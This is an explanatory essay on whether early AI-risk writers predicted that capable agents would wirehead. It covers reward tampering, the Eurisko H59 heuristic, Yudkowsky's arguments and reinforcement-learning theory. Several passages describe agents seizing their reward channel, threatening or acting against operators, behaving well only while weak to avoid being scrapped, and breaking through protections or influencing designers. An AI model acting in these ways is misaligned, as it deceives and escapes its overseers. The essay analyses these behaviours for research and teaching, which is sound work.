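# Did classical AI-risk writers predict that capable agents would wirehead?

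## Reward, utility and wireheading: what a prediction would have to say

In AI research, wireheading means obtaining a signal of success without actually succeeding. Majha, Sarkar and Zagami (2019), in *Categorizing Wireheading in Partially Embedded Agents*, trace the word to experiments in which researchers put an electrode into a rodent's brain and stimulated "reward" directly. Many AI systems learn from a number that represents how well they are doing, and a system that could set that number itself might have no further reason to do the task.

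Before the present generation of AI systems, writers on AI risk often discussed wireheading, in which an agent seizes control of its own reward. A common account now holds that they predicted capable agents would do this, and that trained systems have proved them wrong. Alex Turner, who wrote his doctorate on reinforcement learning theory, makes this charge bluntly in *Many arguments for AI x-risk are wrong* (2024). He quotes Nick Bostrom's *Superintelligence* (2014), which says that reinforcement learning typically involves creating a system that seeks to maximise a reward signal, and that such a system tends to wirehead as it becomes more intelligent. Turner calls this "nonsense". A commenter replied that Bostrom was describing an agent that keeps learning while it acts and maximises long-term consequences, which the chatbots Turner had in mind did not do, at least on the surface. The dispute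 is therefore partly about which kind of system Bostrom meant, and settling it requires some definitions.

### Reward signals, policies and utility functions

In reinforcement learning, an agent takes a series of actions in an environment. After each action, the environment returns an observation and a number called the reward. *Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning* (Everitt and Hutter, 2019) gives the example of chess, where the actions are moves, the observations are board positions, and the reward is zero until the game ends, when it becomes 1, 0 or −1 depending on the result. The agent picks its actions using a policy, which gives each available action a probability in each situation. Training changes the policy so that the agent collects more reward.

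The reward signal is the number the agent receives. Designers choose it to track an event they care about, such as a won game, but some mechanism always has to convert the event into the number. In *Avoiding Wireheading with Value Reinforcement Learning*, Everitt and Hutter (2016) represent this mechanism with a function *d*, which depends on the condition of the agent's sensors. A referee looks at the board and issues an inner reward, say −1 for a loss, and *d* converts it into the reward the agent sees. In ordinary play, *d* leaves the inner reward unchanged. If the agent has rigged its sensor to always report 1, *d* turns every inner reward into 1, and the agent receives the reward for a win even when it loses.

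A utility function also assigns numbers, but it assigns them to outcomes, with higher numbers for better ones. Everything then depends on what counts as an outcome. It may be something the agent observes, or it may be a state of the world, whatever the agent's sensors and registers happen to show. The 2016 paper defines an agent that cares about the reward it sees and another that cares about the world. Both hold the same beliefs, written B(s | a), about how likely a state *s* is to follow an action *a*. They differ in what they add up:

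- The reinforcement learning agent takes the action with the highest V(a) = Σ B(s | a) · B(r | s) · r, where *r* is the reward it will see and the sum runs over all states and rewards.
- The utility agent takes the action with the highest V(a) = Σ B(s | a) · u(s), where u(s) is the worth of the state and the sum runs over all states.

The upper formula describes a reward maximiser, which by definition chooses whatever brings the most expected reward. The lower formula does not contain *r*, so the agent gains nothing by tampering with the reward. Everitt and Hutter illustrate the difference with Robert Nozick's experience machine, a hypothetical device that gives its user the most pleasant delusions while making them useless to the real world. The reinforcement learning agent would enter the machine, but the utility agent would not.

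### Fifty cans or one button

Suppose a robot collects empty cans in an office building. A counter on its bin adds one point to its reward signal for each can, and the robot can find 50 in a normal shift. A button on its casing, left over from testing, adds 1,000 points when pressed, but pressing it uses up the shift, so the robot collects no cans.

| Plan for one shift | Summed reward | Cans collected |
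|---|---|---|
| Collect cans | 50 | 50 |
| Press the button | 1,000 | 0 |

A reward maximiser chooses by the middle column and presses the button, while an agent whose utility is the number of cans collected chooses by the right-hand column and collects cans. Doubt about whether the button works changes little. If the reward maximiser thinks the button works with probability *p*, pressing it yields 1,000*p* points on average, which is more than the 50 from collecting cans whenever *p* is above 5 per cent. The agent that values cans gets no utility from pressing, however likely the button is to work and however many points it gives.

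*AIXIjs* (2017), a JavaScript simulation of reinforcement learning agents, contains nearly this choice. An agent on a grid can earn reward by the rules, or it can step on a tile that sets every later reward to roughly 10 quadrillion. Majha and colleagues ran the demonstration and built further versions of the tile. Their agents had limited computing power and did not always discover the opportunity, but they took it consistently when their planning horizon was long enough. Because all of these agents were built to maximise reward, the runs cannot show whether training would produce a reward maximiser. They do confirm the arithmetic, and they show that an agent must be able to plan far enough ahead to find the shortcut.

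In *Superintelligence and wireheading*, Stuart Armstrong, a researcher who has written often on the subject, suggests that even a utility-based agent may wirehead if one part of its algorithm becomes far more capable than the rest. The formula for a utility agent treats it as a single decision-maker, which a real machine may not be. Armstrong's earlier impression was that wireheading might be a risk for a reinforcement learner seeking to control its reward channel, but not for an agent with utility over states of the world.

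### A robot that was only trained

Now suppose engineers train the robot over thousands of shifts, with one point per can and the button out of reach. Several different policies would earn 50 points a shift. One steers towards cans. Another steers towards anything shiny, and in this building only cans are shiny. A third chooses whichever actions it predicts will raise the points total, which here means picking up cans. Because all three score the same, the reward signal does not distinguish between them.

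If someone then puts the button within reach, the can-seeker keeps collecting cans, the shine-seeker goes to the button only if it is shiny, and the points-planner presses it. Knowing that reward shaped a robot's policy is not enough to tell which of these robots the engineers have built.

Whether the robot would press the button depends on whether it ever hit the button by accident during training, so that the 1,000 points reinforced whatever it had just done. It also depends on whether the robot keeps learning after deployment, whether it plans, and whether its model of the world includes the source of its points. Turner's own argument starts from the gap between reward and goal. He writes that in the methods he considers most useful, reward controls the strength of each update to the network, which is different from being what the network seeks. *Clarifying wireheading terminology*, a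 short online glossary, similarly warns in a footnote that a reward function need not be the policy's final goal.

In their 2019 paper, Everitt and Hutter, who studied idealised agents, analyse incentives, meaning what would help an agent achieve its objective. They focus on incentives because they think these indicate how agents behave in the limit of increasing capability. They add that behaviour in practice also depends on the training algorithm, the training data and even the random seed. A claim about incentives therefore needs further argument before it supports a forecast about a particular product.

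### Five behaviours under one word

Even for a given agent, "it will wirehead" can mean at least five things. One is *self-stimulation*, or pressing the button, which is the nearest equivalent to the rat and its electrode. *Clarifying wireheading terminology* uses "wireheading" only for this case, in which an agent tampers directly with the reward signal before it reaches the learning algorithm, for example by setting the register that holds it.

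*Reward seizure* means taking control of the channel that delivers reward, if necessary by acting against the people who operate it. For a reward maximiser with a long future, this can follow from the same arithmetic, though it sounds like a much wilder prediction. Suppose the robot expects to work 100 shifts, and its owners will scrap it if they catch it pressing the button. Pressing at once earns 1,000 points and then nothing. Honest work earns 5,000. Pressing on every shift, with the owners unable to interfere, earns 100,000. A robot that understands this may collect cans for as long as it is weak, so its good conduct during that time is little evidence of what it is maximising. *Pessimism About Unknown Unknowns Inspires Conservatism* (2020) says in its appendix that wireheading that is both successful and stable could plausibly require control of all existing infrastructure. In *Defining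 AI wireheading* (2019), Armstrong gives a smaller-scale example, an AI that controls the weather and receives reward for raising air pressure. He counts it as clear wireheading if the AI threatens the humans who decide what reward to send.

The robot could also tape a photograph of a full bin over its own camera. This is *self-delusion*, the replacement of one's observations with preferred ones, and it helps the robot only if its points depend on the picture. Majha and colleagues draw this distinction with causal diagrams, in which an agent has no incentive to falsify what it sees if no causal path runs from the observation to the reward. Self-delusion is also the sense of "wireheading" that people most easily apply to machines without a reward signal. In *Wireheading, the Delusion Box and Model-Based Utility Functions*, Bill Hibbard concedes that there is no precise analogy between such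 machines and the rat, but considers self-delusion the natural way to extend the term to them.

In *rewriting one's goals*, the robot edits its own program so that an empty bin counts as 1,000 cans, and leaves the camera and the counter alone. Brian Tomasik (2014), an essayist on the ethics of AI and animal suffering, suggested, "crudely" by his own account, that whether an agent wireheads depends on whether it judges such an edit by the goal it will have afterwards or the goal it has now. The robot would score the edit at 1,000 by its future goal, but at zero by its current one, because it foresees an empty bin. Everitt and Hutter's 2016 paper left out self-modification, which they treated in a companion paper.

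Finally, the robot might tip out its bin and pick up the same 50 cans twenty times. That too earns 1,000 points, but the counter works correctly and has not been tampered with. This is *specification gaming*, in which the agent does what the designers rewarded instead of what they wanted. The best-known case is an AI that played the boat-racing game CoastRunners and circled for points instead of finishing the course. The Conversation's *Drugs, robots and the pursuit of pleasure* presents the boat as an instance of what some researchers call wireheading. Majha and colleagues class it as a separate kind of failure. Armstrong, in *Defining AI wireheading*, thinks it is probably not wireheading, because his definition requires the agent to manipulate a measurement channel much narrower than the goal being measured. By that rule, an agent meant to raise air pressure would be wireheading if it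 pumped air into small domes around the world's barometers, but not if it filled the atmosphere with carbon dioxide. He admits that the line between the two would blur if the domes grew and merged.

The border between specification gaming and wireheading is blurred, but it matters for judging predictions. A circling boat is good evidence that specification gaming happens, but it neither confirms nor refutes a prediction that some agent will take over its reward channel.

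### Four questions to put to a prediction

Besides the behaviour the writer meant, a prediction of wireheading has four parts: who made it, for which agent, under what conditions, and how firmly. In 2016, for example, Everitt and Hutter wrote about a reinforcement learning agent that maximises reward by definition. Their prediction depended on the agent's intelligence. A moderately intelligent chess agent would simply try to win, but they stated without qualification that a sufficiently intelligent one would modify its sensors.

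Tomasik expected simple reinforcement learners to wirehead only by accident, as when a light-seeking robot gets stuck against a bulb, because they would not be smart enough to understand how wireheading works. He thought more sophisticated agents, with beliefs about the world and goals defined over it, would generally refuse to wirehead, provided they judged each change to themselves by their present goals. He called the argument speculative and said that experience with real AIs might prove it wrong. The other work forecasts wireheading for advanced agents, whereas Tomasik mostly forecasts its absence. Roman Yampolskiy, a computer scientist who completed a survey of the question in 2013, noted that many people also thought rational self-improving machines would choose not to wirehead, though he considered the problem unsolved for such machines.

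The label "classical AI-risk writers" best fits those who argued from idealised agents between about 2000 and 2016: Eliezer Yudkowsky of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), the computer scientist Steve Omohundro, Bostrom, and Marcus Hutter with the researchers who studied AIXI, his mathematical ideal of a reinforcement learner. Turner's *Many arguments for AI x-risk are wrong* names a smaller group, MIRI and Bostrom, as "the original people". That list excludes Hutter and the AIXI researchers, and with them the unqualified forecast about the chess agent.

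A later closing date for the classical period would seem to strengthen the case that its writers predicted wireheading. In *2025-era reward hacking does not show that reward is the optimization target*, Turner recalls that prominent thinkers, including Yudkowsky, were confidently forecasting disaster from reward optimisation in 2022. *Advanced Artificial Agents Intervene in the Provision of Reward*, also later than the classical period, derives an incentive for a formal, idealised agent to interfere with its own reward. Both belong to the history of the idea, but neither is evidence of what Yudkowsky expected in 2001 or Omohundro in 2008.

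## From self-stimulating rats to the "wirehead fallacy", 1954 to 2001

The experiments behind the word "wireheading" began at McGill University in Montreal in the early 1950s. The psychologist James Olds described their origin in a 1956 magazine article, which the National Academy of Sciences (2024) quotes in its memoir of him. The experiments combined Walter Hess's technique for probing the brain with B. F. Skinner's technique of measuring motivation by how much an animal will work for something.

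In *Positive reinforcement produced by electrical stimulation of septal area and other regions*, Olds and Milner (1954) studied rats that could stimulate their own brains through an implanted electrode. They put each rat in a box with a large lever, which Peter Milner had built, according to Norgren (2015) in *James Olds and Pleasure in the Brain*. Each press sent a brief pulse through the electrode, and the rat received nothing else for it. Rats with electrodes in the septal area, a region in the middle of the brain, pressed continually (NeuWrite West, *Olds & Milner, 1954*). The pulses reinforced pressing at a rate comparable to natural rewards, so Olds and Milner inferred that the stimulation was rewarding in itself.

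The experiment ran over two days and included periods when the lever delivered no current. According to revision notes from SimpleStudy, a website for students, the septal rats responded more than 75 per cent of the time with the current on and less than 22 per cent with it off. Rats with electrodes at some other brain sites did not press at all, perhaps because stimulation there was unpleasant.

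Later retellings are more dramatic. In Yampolskiy's version, the rats stimulate themselves without rest, cross an electrified grid to reach the lever, lose interest in food, water, sleep and sex, and die early. The most quoted figures, 24 hours of pressing at up to 5,000 presses an hour, come from Olds's 1956 article, and the caption to Macmillan's *Lever pressing for electrical stimulation to the brain* makes clear that they describe only some of his rats. A 1959 experiment also gives reason to doubt that the appetite for stimulation was limitless. Purdue University Fort Wayne's *Stein & Ray (1959) Figure 1* reproduces results from two rats, each of which had two levers. Both levers delivered the same pulses, but one raised the current slightly with each press and the other lowered it. Over sessions of six and four hours, each rat switched levers often enough to keep the current within a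 fairly narrow range.

The rats are an awkward precedent for what capable machines would do, because a rat did not work out in advance that the lever would stimulate its brain. It pressed the lever, received the current, and then pressed more often, much like the can-collecting robot that hits the test button by accident during training. The experiment gives no direct evidence about an agent like the reward maximiser, which learns from the wiring diagram what the button does and heads for it without ever having pressed it.

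The word "wireheading" seems to have come from fiction. In *Creating Friendly AI 1.0*, Yudkowsky (2001) credits it to Larry Niven's story "Death by Ecstasy", in which people wire electrodes into their pleasure centres, and mentions Spider Robinson's novel *Mindkiller* (1982) as another treatment. This is broadly consistent with the usual derivation from Olds and Milner, whose experiments demonstrated the phenomenon that the fiction named. But a human wirehead presumably knows what the wire is for, so the fictional case is closer than the rat experiments to the worry about intelligent machines.

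### Eurisko and heuristic H59

The first well-known machine example came from Eurisko, a program that had neither an electrode nor a reward signal in the modern sense. Douglas Lenat developed it at Stanford University to make discoveries in fields such as mathematics, circuit design and games, and described it in *EURISKO* in 1983. It applied heuristics, which are rules of thumb with an "if" part and a "then" part. One heuristic recommended trying to generalise any operation that had often succeeded. The heuristics were data that Eurisko could examine and rewrite, so it could also search for better ones.

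Eurisko stored each concept or heuristic as a record with named slots. The Worth slot held a rating of the item's value, up to 1,000. The MyCreator slot held the name of the person who had typed the item in or the heuristic that had produced it. Alicia Patterson Foundation's *Eurisko, the Computer with a Mind of Its Own*, a journalist's report on the project, recounts that every MyCreator slot contained Lenat's name at the start of one set of experiments, and that the names of heuristics gradually filled more of them.

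One of the first heuristics that Eurisko produced, H59, quickly reached a Worth of 999. Lenat and his colleagues were excited, but could not see what it was doing to deserve the score. They found that H59 added its own name to the list of discoverers whenever a new conjecture of high worth appeared. Lenat found this kind of cheating particularly hard to prevent, because the rules had full access to the program's code, including any safeguard he wrote there. He eventually set aside a small "meta-level" of code that the rest of the system could not modify.

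The same paper contains a good example of specification gaming, which helps show how H59 differed. Lenat entered Eurisko in a tournament of a naval war game, Traveller TCS, where it won with fleets that experienced players had jeered at. Some of its success came from oddities in the rules. A hit on a ship's crew, for instance, reduced the crew to the largest power of ten below its current number. Eurisko designed ships that needed 99 people and put 101 aboard, so that the first hit left 100 and did no harm. Lenat called such finds loopholes and did not mind them, since his aim was to win the tournament. The ships still had to win battles under the rules as written, whereas H59 earned its score by corrupting the record of who had discovered what, without discovering anything itself.

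It would be a stretch, though, to call Eurisko an agent that wanted a high score. The program produced a rule whose effect the scoring system rated highly, so the rule succeeded. A description on LessWrong, an online forum where much of the AI-risk discussion has taken place, compares heuristics of this kind to viruses and says the inserted name would have caused the rule to be used more often. Like a virus, such a rule can spread without a plan. H59 therefore shows that rules can corrupt the system that scores them if they can edit it, even when the process that produces them has very little foresight. It is weaker evidence about what a planning agent would choose.

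Yampolskiy takes both of his historical examples of machine wireheading from Eurisko. One is H59. In the other, described in a passage he attributes to Lenat, the program changed its own standards of judgement overnight so that making no errors counted for as much as making new discoveries. It could then meet the new standard by doing nothing until morning. This is closer to rewriting one's goals than to pressing a button. Lenat's paper also describes Eurisko creating a heuristic for deleting all machine-made heuristics, on the basis that all of them were terrible. The problem corrected itself because Eurisko deleted that heuristic among the first.

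Lenat presented H59 and the self-deleting heuristic as "bugs". Eighteen years later, another writer interpreted H59 as an early sign of a general problem for advanced AI, and also thought that most people had misunderstood that problem.

### A goal system without pleasure or pain

Yudkowsky published *Creating Friendly AI* in June 2001 through the Singularity Institute, later renamed MIRI. The nearly book-length work is about how to design an AI that benefits people and continues to do so after it becomes far more intelligent than they are and can rewrite its own code. Its discussion of wireheading is part of a longer argument against assuming that machines would share human motives.

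The design distinguishes supergoals from subgoals. An AI values a supergoal for its own sake and a subgoal only because it predicts that the subgoal will lead to something else it values. In Yudkowsky's example, someone who wants a wet sponge has a reason to put a dry sponge in water. They lose that reason if they stop wanting a wet sponge or learn that water will not make the dry one wet. The AI uses predictions of this kind to derive the desirability of actions from the supergoal they would bring about.

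Yudkowsky argues, with a worked example, that such a system can learn from success and failure without any equivalent of pleasure or pain. An AI with a camera, a microphone and control of a computer monitor has the goal of causing a loud noise. During a thunderstorm, it detects that flashes are followed by noise. It assigns a probability of 80 per cent to the hypothesis that flashes cause noise, and a probability of 95 per cent that a flash will produce a noise if the hypothesis is true. If a noise is worth 100, flashing the monitor is worth 0.80 × 0.95 × 100 = 76, minus 1 for the effort. The AI flashes the monitor, but no noise follows.

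In 76 of 100 equally likely worlds where the AI has flashed the monitor, the hypothesis is true and a noise follows. In 4 it is true but no noise follows, and in 20 it is false and no noise follows. If the AI hears nothing, only the last 24 worlds remain, and the hypothesis is true in 4 of them, so the AI's credence falls to about 17 per cent. Another flash is now worth about 16, which still justifies the effort. After a second failure the credence is about 1 per cent and the AI gives up, so ordinary probability theory makes it stop as frustration would. Yudkowsky thought the method would remain consistent when the AI reflected on its own future attempts, but admitted that he "can't be bothered to prove this result" and offered to credit any reader who did.

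In a footnote to the example, Yudkowsky writes that the AI may value a loud signal from its microphone, or it may value something outside itself that is very strongly tied to that signal. He declines to ask which for the purpose of explaining how the AI learns, and the calculation is the same either way as long as the microphone is working normally. The difference matters for wireheading, however, and removing pleasure and pain from a design does not settle what its supergoal refers to. An AI that valued the signal would be just as satisfied if someone fed a recording into the microphone cable, while one that valued the thing outside itself would not.

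### Three arguments against the wirehead fallacy

Yudkowsky said people often objected to the whole project of Friendly AI on the grounds that any superintelligence would maximise its own pleasure and minimise its own pain, because nothing else would be rational. He replied that pleasure and pain evolved because animals that could not reason about their mistakes needed feedback. An AI that slips on a banana skin, he argued, can work out which of its habits caused the fall and adjust them deliberately.

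He gave the name "wirehead fallacy" to a subtler version of the objection. It holds that every goal system contains pleasure by definition, because something in it must register that a goal has been achieved, and that the code that registers this will become more important to the system than the goal. Critics now attribute this prediction to the classical AI-risk writers, but in 2001 one of those writers was arguing against it, and the people who held it were sceptics about Friendly AI.

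His reply to the subtler version has three parts. First, the piece of code need not be an automatic mechanism like the one in the human brain. The AI could notice by ordinary conscious thought that it had reached a goal.

This argument is the weakest of the three, because a thought is also an event inside the machine, and something other than success could cause it, such as a photograph taped over the camera. But the argument does remove the assumption that every AI must contain a pleasure meter, separate from its beliefs about the world, which it could discover and turn up.

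If indicators inevitably displace the things they indicate, the result is a regress. Suppose a mind keeps a counter of the goals it has achieved, and decides that its real goal is to raise the counter without limit, consuming whole solar systems to store ever larger numbers. The mind also has beliefs about what the counter reads, and those beliefs are themselves indicators. It should therefore come to prefer believing that the number is large to making it large, and so on with no natural end.

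The regress argument works against the claim that minds routinely confuse indicators with goals. A mind that can want a high counter, and not just the belief that the counter is high, can already tell an indicator from what it indicates, so there is no obvious reason it couldn't do the same with its original goal. But the argument does not apply to an agent whose designers made the counter its goal. A reward maximiser has the counter as its goal by definition, so the regress stops there without any confusion.

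Yudkowsky called his last argument the most subtle. It concerns how an AI would evaluate a future in which its goal system had broken down and given it enormous pleasure. Humans tend to look forward to pleasure, and Yudkowsky observes that this anticipation, not the pleasure itself, affects their decisions, because the pleasure comes after the choice. The AI, he writes, would react to the prospect with "Uh oh" rather than "Oh boy!" It would judge that future by how far it fulfilled the AI's present supergoals, not by whether its future self would be content.

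He applies the same reasoning elsewhere in the book to cases unrelated to pleasure. In one, an AI finds that retaliating when attacked sometimes serves its goals, and considers making retaliation an instinct. This would save perhaps a millisecond each time, but the AI would then retaliate even when thinking first would have shown that it was harmful. Judged by the goals the AI has before the change, the time saved is not worth the harm. This is the idea of goal preservation, which Omohundro put in economic terms several years later.

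Yudkowsky's conclusion depends on how the AI views its goal system. He writes that a wirehead short-circuit is a visible design flaw if the AI views that system as a means to its goals, that is, if it regards the machinery that stores and applies its goals as useful for getting things done in the world. If the AI instead wants the machinery's output itself, judging the future by its present goals leads it to welcome the short-circuit. So the argument shows how one kind of agent would protect itself, but not how many real machines would be of that kind.

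Yudkowsky wanted the AI to treat its supergoals as uncertain, because its programmers might have made mistakes, and to allow that a later version of itself might have better ones. Such an AI could in principle mistake a wireheaded successor for a wiser one. Yudkowsky was confident that it would "definitely not identify with a wireheaded future self", citing what he called the rule of derivative validity, which holds that an effect cannot have greater validity than its cause. If a stray "q" appears while an AI is typing the word "friendly", the AI deletes it, since nothing in its plan put the letter there. It should likewise delete a goal that arose from a flipped bit in memory.

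The rule would give an AI grounds for rejecting a goal that it had acquired by accident. However, Yudkowsky described the rule as both enormously powerful and fundamentally flawed. It requires every valid cause to have an earlier valid cause, but there were no valid causes before there was life on Earth. He proposed ways around this problem and admitted to being slightly shaky on part of the answer. His firmest statement about wireheading therefore depends partly on a philosophical argument he had not finished.

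### Sealing off the goal system

Yudkowsky still considered wireheading a practical danger. He described a self-modifying system that wrecks or exploits its own goals as "literally the oldest problem in Friendly AI", and quoted Lenat's account of H59 in full. He distinguishes three terms in his glossary. A *wirehead AI* has substituted the indicator of success for the supergoal itself. The *wirehead fallacy* is the belief that any sufficiently intelligent being must value pleasure above everything. The *wirehead problem* is a failure that can actually occur, in which an internal indicator becomes the real supergoal or some part of the mind cheats by assigning itself desirability. H59 is his example of the wirehead problem.

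Yudkowsky thought that Eurisko had cheated because it was too simple to predict the results of altering its own code. He considered its search only somewhat more intelligent than the blind search of evolution, and thought that a moderately mature AI would recognise the consequences as bad. His example is a subgoal that has a 90 per cent chance of leading to its parent goal. Changing the stored figure to 100 per cent would give the subgoal more time and resources, and an AI might think this an improvement if it looked no further. If it also saw that its other goals would lose those resources, it would leave the figure alone.

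Yudkowsky's design also differs from Eurisko in which parts can change the program. Eurisko's heuristics could write to the program directly, so one of them could promote itself. In Yudkowsky's design, subgoals cannot act. A higher-level process makes every decision, including decisions to modify the AI, and evaluates them only by how well they are likely to fulfil the supergoals. He complained that people kept imagining "rogue" subgoals that would defend or promote themselves, and insisted that subgoals have no such power. That is true of his system by design, but it need not be true of systems built differently, and none of his three arguments covers a policy shaped by reward during training.

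Yudkowsky recommended a simple ban for an AI too immature to foresee the effects of changing itself. The AI should treat any change that explicitly refers to the goal system as possibly problematic, and should not make it unless it can project the consequences. The ban would have the same effect as Lenat's protected code, except that the AI would obey because its programmers had told it that such changes were probably very undesirable. It could relax the ban as its predictions improved, and Yudkowsky expected this flexibility to arrive just when it was needed.

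H59 gives some reason to doubt that the ban would be enough. The heuristic got its high score by adding a name to a list of discoverers, without rewriting Eurisko's goals or setting its own Worth to 999. A check for explicit references to the goal system would have caught this only if the programmers had thought to count the list as part of that system. An AI's ability to foresee the effects of a change also may not always keep pace with its ability to make one.

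Yudkowsky did not think permanently sealing the code was the answer either. He accepted that Lenat's solution had worked for Eurisko and would probably work in the early stages of any AI, but not in the long term. Yampolskiy, citing the book, later gave several reasons. A system that cannot access its own reward function may be less capable than one that can. A superintelligent system would probably break through the protection or find someone else to do so. If it realised that its designers had deliberately restricted it, it might also start trying to influence them.

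Yudkowsky wanted an AI that could change its goals but saw no reason to corrupt them. He answered the question of how to stop a self-modifying AI from altering its goal system with "You don't!" He pointed out that Gandhi was free to become evil, but cared about people and could see that they would get hurt if he did.

On this view, the danger of accidental wireheading is greatest when an AI can edit itself but cannot yet foresee what the edits will do, and it shrinks as the AI becomes more intelligent. This is the opposite of the common account, in which greater intelligence leads to wireheading. The argument applies only to an AI with goals about the world outside itself. Yudkowsky later reached a very different conclusion about AIXI, whose goal is the reward signal itself.

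## The reward hypothesis and the step from definition to prediction

Yudkowsky's argument covered machines with goals about the outside world. Reinforcement learning expresses the goal as a reward signal instead. Richard Sutton, co-author of the field's standard textbook, generalised this practice in his *reward hypothesis*, which holds that "all of what we mean by goals and purposes" amounts to maximising the expected total of a single number that the agent receives over time. *On the Expressivity of Markov Reward* (Abel et al., 2021) credits the wording to Sutton in 2004 and Michael Littman in 2017.

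The argument from the reward hypothesis to a forecast of wireheading combines several claims that need different evidence, even though the forecast seems to follow almost immediately. The reasoning is that if every goal amounts to maximising reward, a very capable agent will be very good at getting reward, and the surest way to get it is to control its source.

### The quantity to maximise

In *Finite Markov Decision Processes*, a chapter of the textbook's 2018 edition, Sutton and Barto call the quantity that the agent tries to maximise the *return*. If the agent receives the reward Rₜ₊₁ after its action at time *t*, Rₜ₊₂ after the next action, and so on, the return is:

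Gₜ = Rₜ₊₁ + γRₜ₊₂ + γ²Rₜ₊₃ + … = Σ γᵏRₜ₊ₖ₊₁, summed over k = 0, 1, 2, …

The discount rate γ lies between 0 and 1 and determines how much later rewards count. At γ = 0 the agent considers only the next reward, and it gives later rewards more weight as γ approaches 1. Discounting also keeps the sum of rewards finite when a task never ends. A reward of 1 at every step adds up to 1/(1 − γ). A task that ends, such as a game of chess, does not need discounting.

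The discount rate, γ, can determine whether tampering earns more reward than honest work. The can-collecting robot described earlier earns 50 points for an honest shift and 1,000 for pressing the leftover test button. Suppose its owners always notice a press and scrap the robot after that shift. Pressing is then worth 1,000, while working honestly forever is worth 50/(1 − γ). If γ is 0.9, honest work is worth 500 and the robot should press the button. If γ is 0.99, honest work is worth 5,000 and the robot should collect cans. The two options are equal at γ = 0.95.

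### Why the textbook agent cannot wirehead

In the first edition of *Reinforcement Learning* (1998), Sutton and Barto describe maximising total reward as the agent's "sole objective" and compare reward to pleasure and pain. They add that the reward function "must necessarily be unalterable by the agent".

In their 2018 chapter, Sutton and Barto treat anything that the agent cannot change arbitrarily as part of its environment. By this rule, a robot's motors and sensors usually lie outside the agent, and so does the machinery that computes its reward, even if it is inside the robot's casing. The agent may know exactly how this machinery works but cannot change it arbitrarily, because the reward computation defines the task.

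This is a rule for setting up a problem, and it does not describe what a physical machine can reach. It suits a simulated maze, where the learner has no access to the code that issues the reward. If engineers apply it to the can robot and leave the button out of their model, the formal problem contains no way of tampering, and no theorem about the model covers a robot that finds the button. If they include the button, pressing it is an ordinary action that earns 1,000 points, and a policy of pressing it may be the correct solution. Neither model can therefore represent wireheading as a failure.

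To represent the failure, the model needs a second quantity for what the designers meant to reward. Everitt and Hutter added the inner reward, which is the referee's verdict before it passes through the agent's sensor. They note that practitioners take for granted that the agent receives the reward they provide. They consider this assumption natural until a highly intelligent agent has enough incentive to find a way to make the two rewards differ.

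Sutton and Barto do discuss specification gaming. They advise designers to reward a chess program only for winning, because a program that also earned points for taking pieces might learn to take them even when doing so loses the game. Their 2018 chapter includes a robot that collects empty drink cans in an office. It earns one point per can and loses three if its battery runs flat and someone has to rescue it. The robot can search for cans, wait for someone to bring one, or go back to recharge, but it has no action that changes its point count directly.

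### Four claims about one button

After listing several examples, Sutton and Barto write in the 2018 chapter that "the agent always learns to maximize its reward". A reader could take this sentence, together with the reward hypothesis, to support any of four claims:

- Any goal can be written as a reward.
- An optimal policy maximises reward.
- A learning algorithm converges to an optimal policy.
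- The resulting agent wants reward.

The can robot shows why each of these needs an extra premise before it supports a forecast of wireheading.

The engineers want the robot to collect cans. A suitable reward function exists on paper. It gives one point for each can the robot really picks up and nothing for pressing a button, so an agent that maximised it would leave the button alone. But the engineers have actually built a counter with a test button attached. A prediction of wireheading therefore needs the premise that, in some situation the agent can bring about, the signal it receives differs from the function the designers intended. The reward hypothesis does not supply that premise, because it is equally compatible with a reward that would be safe to maximise.

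By definition, an optimal policy maximises expected return. Whether it tampers depends on the available actions, the rewards they yield and how much future reward counts. For the robot whose owners scrap it after one press, tampering is optimal at γ = 0.9, but behaving is optimal at γ = 0.99.

The claim that training will find the optimal policy is much less certain. Suppose the owners no longer punish pressing the button, and the robot keeps a running average of the points each of its two actions has earned. Both averages start at zero. On its first shift the robot happens to collect cans, so the average for collecting rises to 50. If it always chooses the action with the higher average, it will collect cans forever, even though pressing the button would earn 20 times as much.

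The usual remedy is exploration, which means sometimes trying an action that does not look best. If the robot chooses at random between its two actions on one shift in 100, it will press the button on about one shift in 200. The probability that it has never pressed is about 61 per cent after 100 shifts, but below 1 per cent after 1,000. Once it has pressed, its average reward for pressing jumps to 1,000, and it presses on almost every later shift.

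Even for simple averages, Sutton and Barto guarantee convergence to the true values only as the number of visits to each state approaches infinity. When there are too many states to keep a separate average for each, the learner has to approximate, and its accuracy depends heavily on the form of the approximation. Real tampering may also be much harder to stumble on than a single button. If it took ten particular steps in a row, with ten options at each step, random choices would complete the sequence about once in 10 billion attempts. Turner later used this gap between the theorem and actual training in his argument that trained agents need not seek reward.

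A robot that plans could discover what the button does without pressing it. Sutton and Barto list a model of the environment as an optional part of a reinforcement learning system. The agent can use this model to consider possible futures before it experiences them. If the model included the counter's wiring, the robot could work out that the button gives 1,000 points. The prediction would then depend on whether the robot's model is right about the reward mechanism in situations the robot has never encountered, rather than on the premise about exploration. AIXI plans over all computable environments by definition, but engineers would have to check what a trained robot's model contains.

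**Wanting reward.** Suppose training has produced two robots that press the button on every shift. One plans for points, and the other keeps a running average of the points each action has earned. After each has pressed 100 times, for 1,000 points a press, the engineers disconnect the button. If the planner knows about the change, it goes straight back to collecting cans. The other robot keeps pressing. It would need 1,900 unrewarded presses to bring its average for pressing down to 50, and it will never stop if the engineers have switched off its learning. Both robots behaved identically and maximised reward while the button worked, but only the planner could be said to want reward. To tell them apart, the engineers need a test in which the action that used to bring reward no longer does.

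### What later work settled about reward and goals

Research on the reward hypothesis has mostly been about the first of these claims, that any goal can be written as a reward. Abel and colleagues imagined a designer, Alice, who wants to choose a reward that will lead a learning agent, Bob, to do a task she has in mind. They considered three kinds of task: a set of acceptable behaviours, a ranking of behaviours, and a ranking of the possible sequences of events. They proved that reward can express many such tasks, but that each kind includes some tasks that no Markov reward function can express. A Markov reward function depends only on the present situation and action.

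For example, a robot passes through two rooms on each shift and can keep to the left or the right in each. Alice doesn't mind which side it chooses, as long as it keeps to the same side in both rooms. The rewards for left and right are *a* and *b* in the first room, and *c* and *d* in the second. Alice needs the two consistent routes, worth *a* + *c* and *b* + *d*, to tie for first place, ahead of the mixed routes, worth *a* + *d* and *b* + *c*. But each pair of routes adds up to *a* + *b* + *c* + *d*, so if the consistent routes tie, at least one mixed route must score at least as well, whatever numbers Alice picks. She can fix this by including the side the robot took in the first room in the robot's description of the second room.

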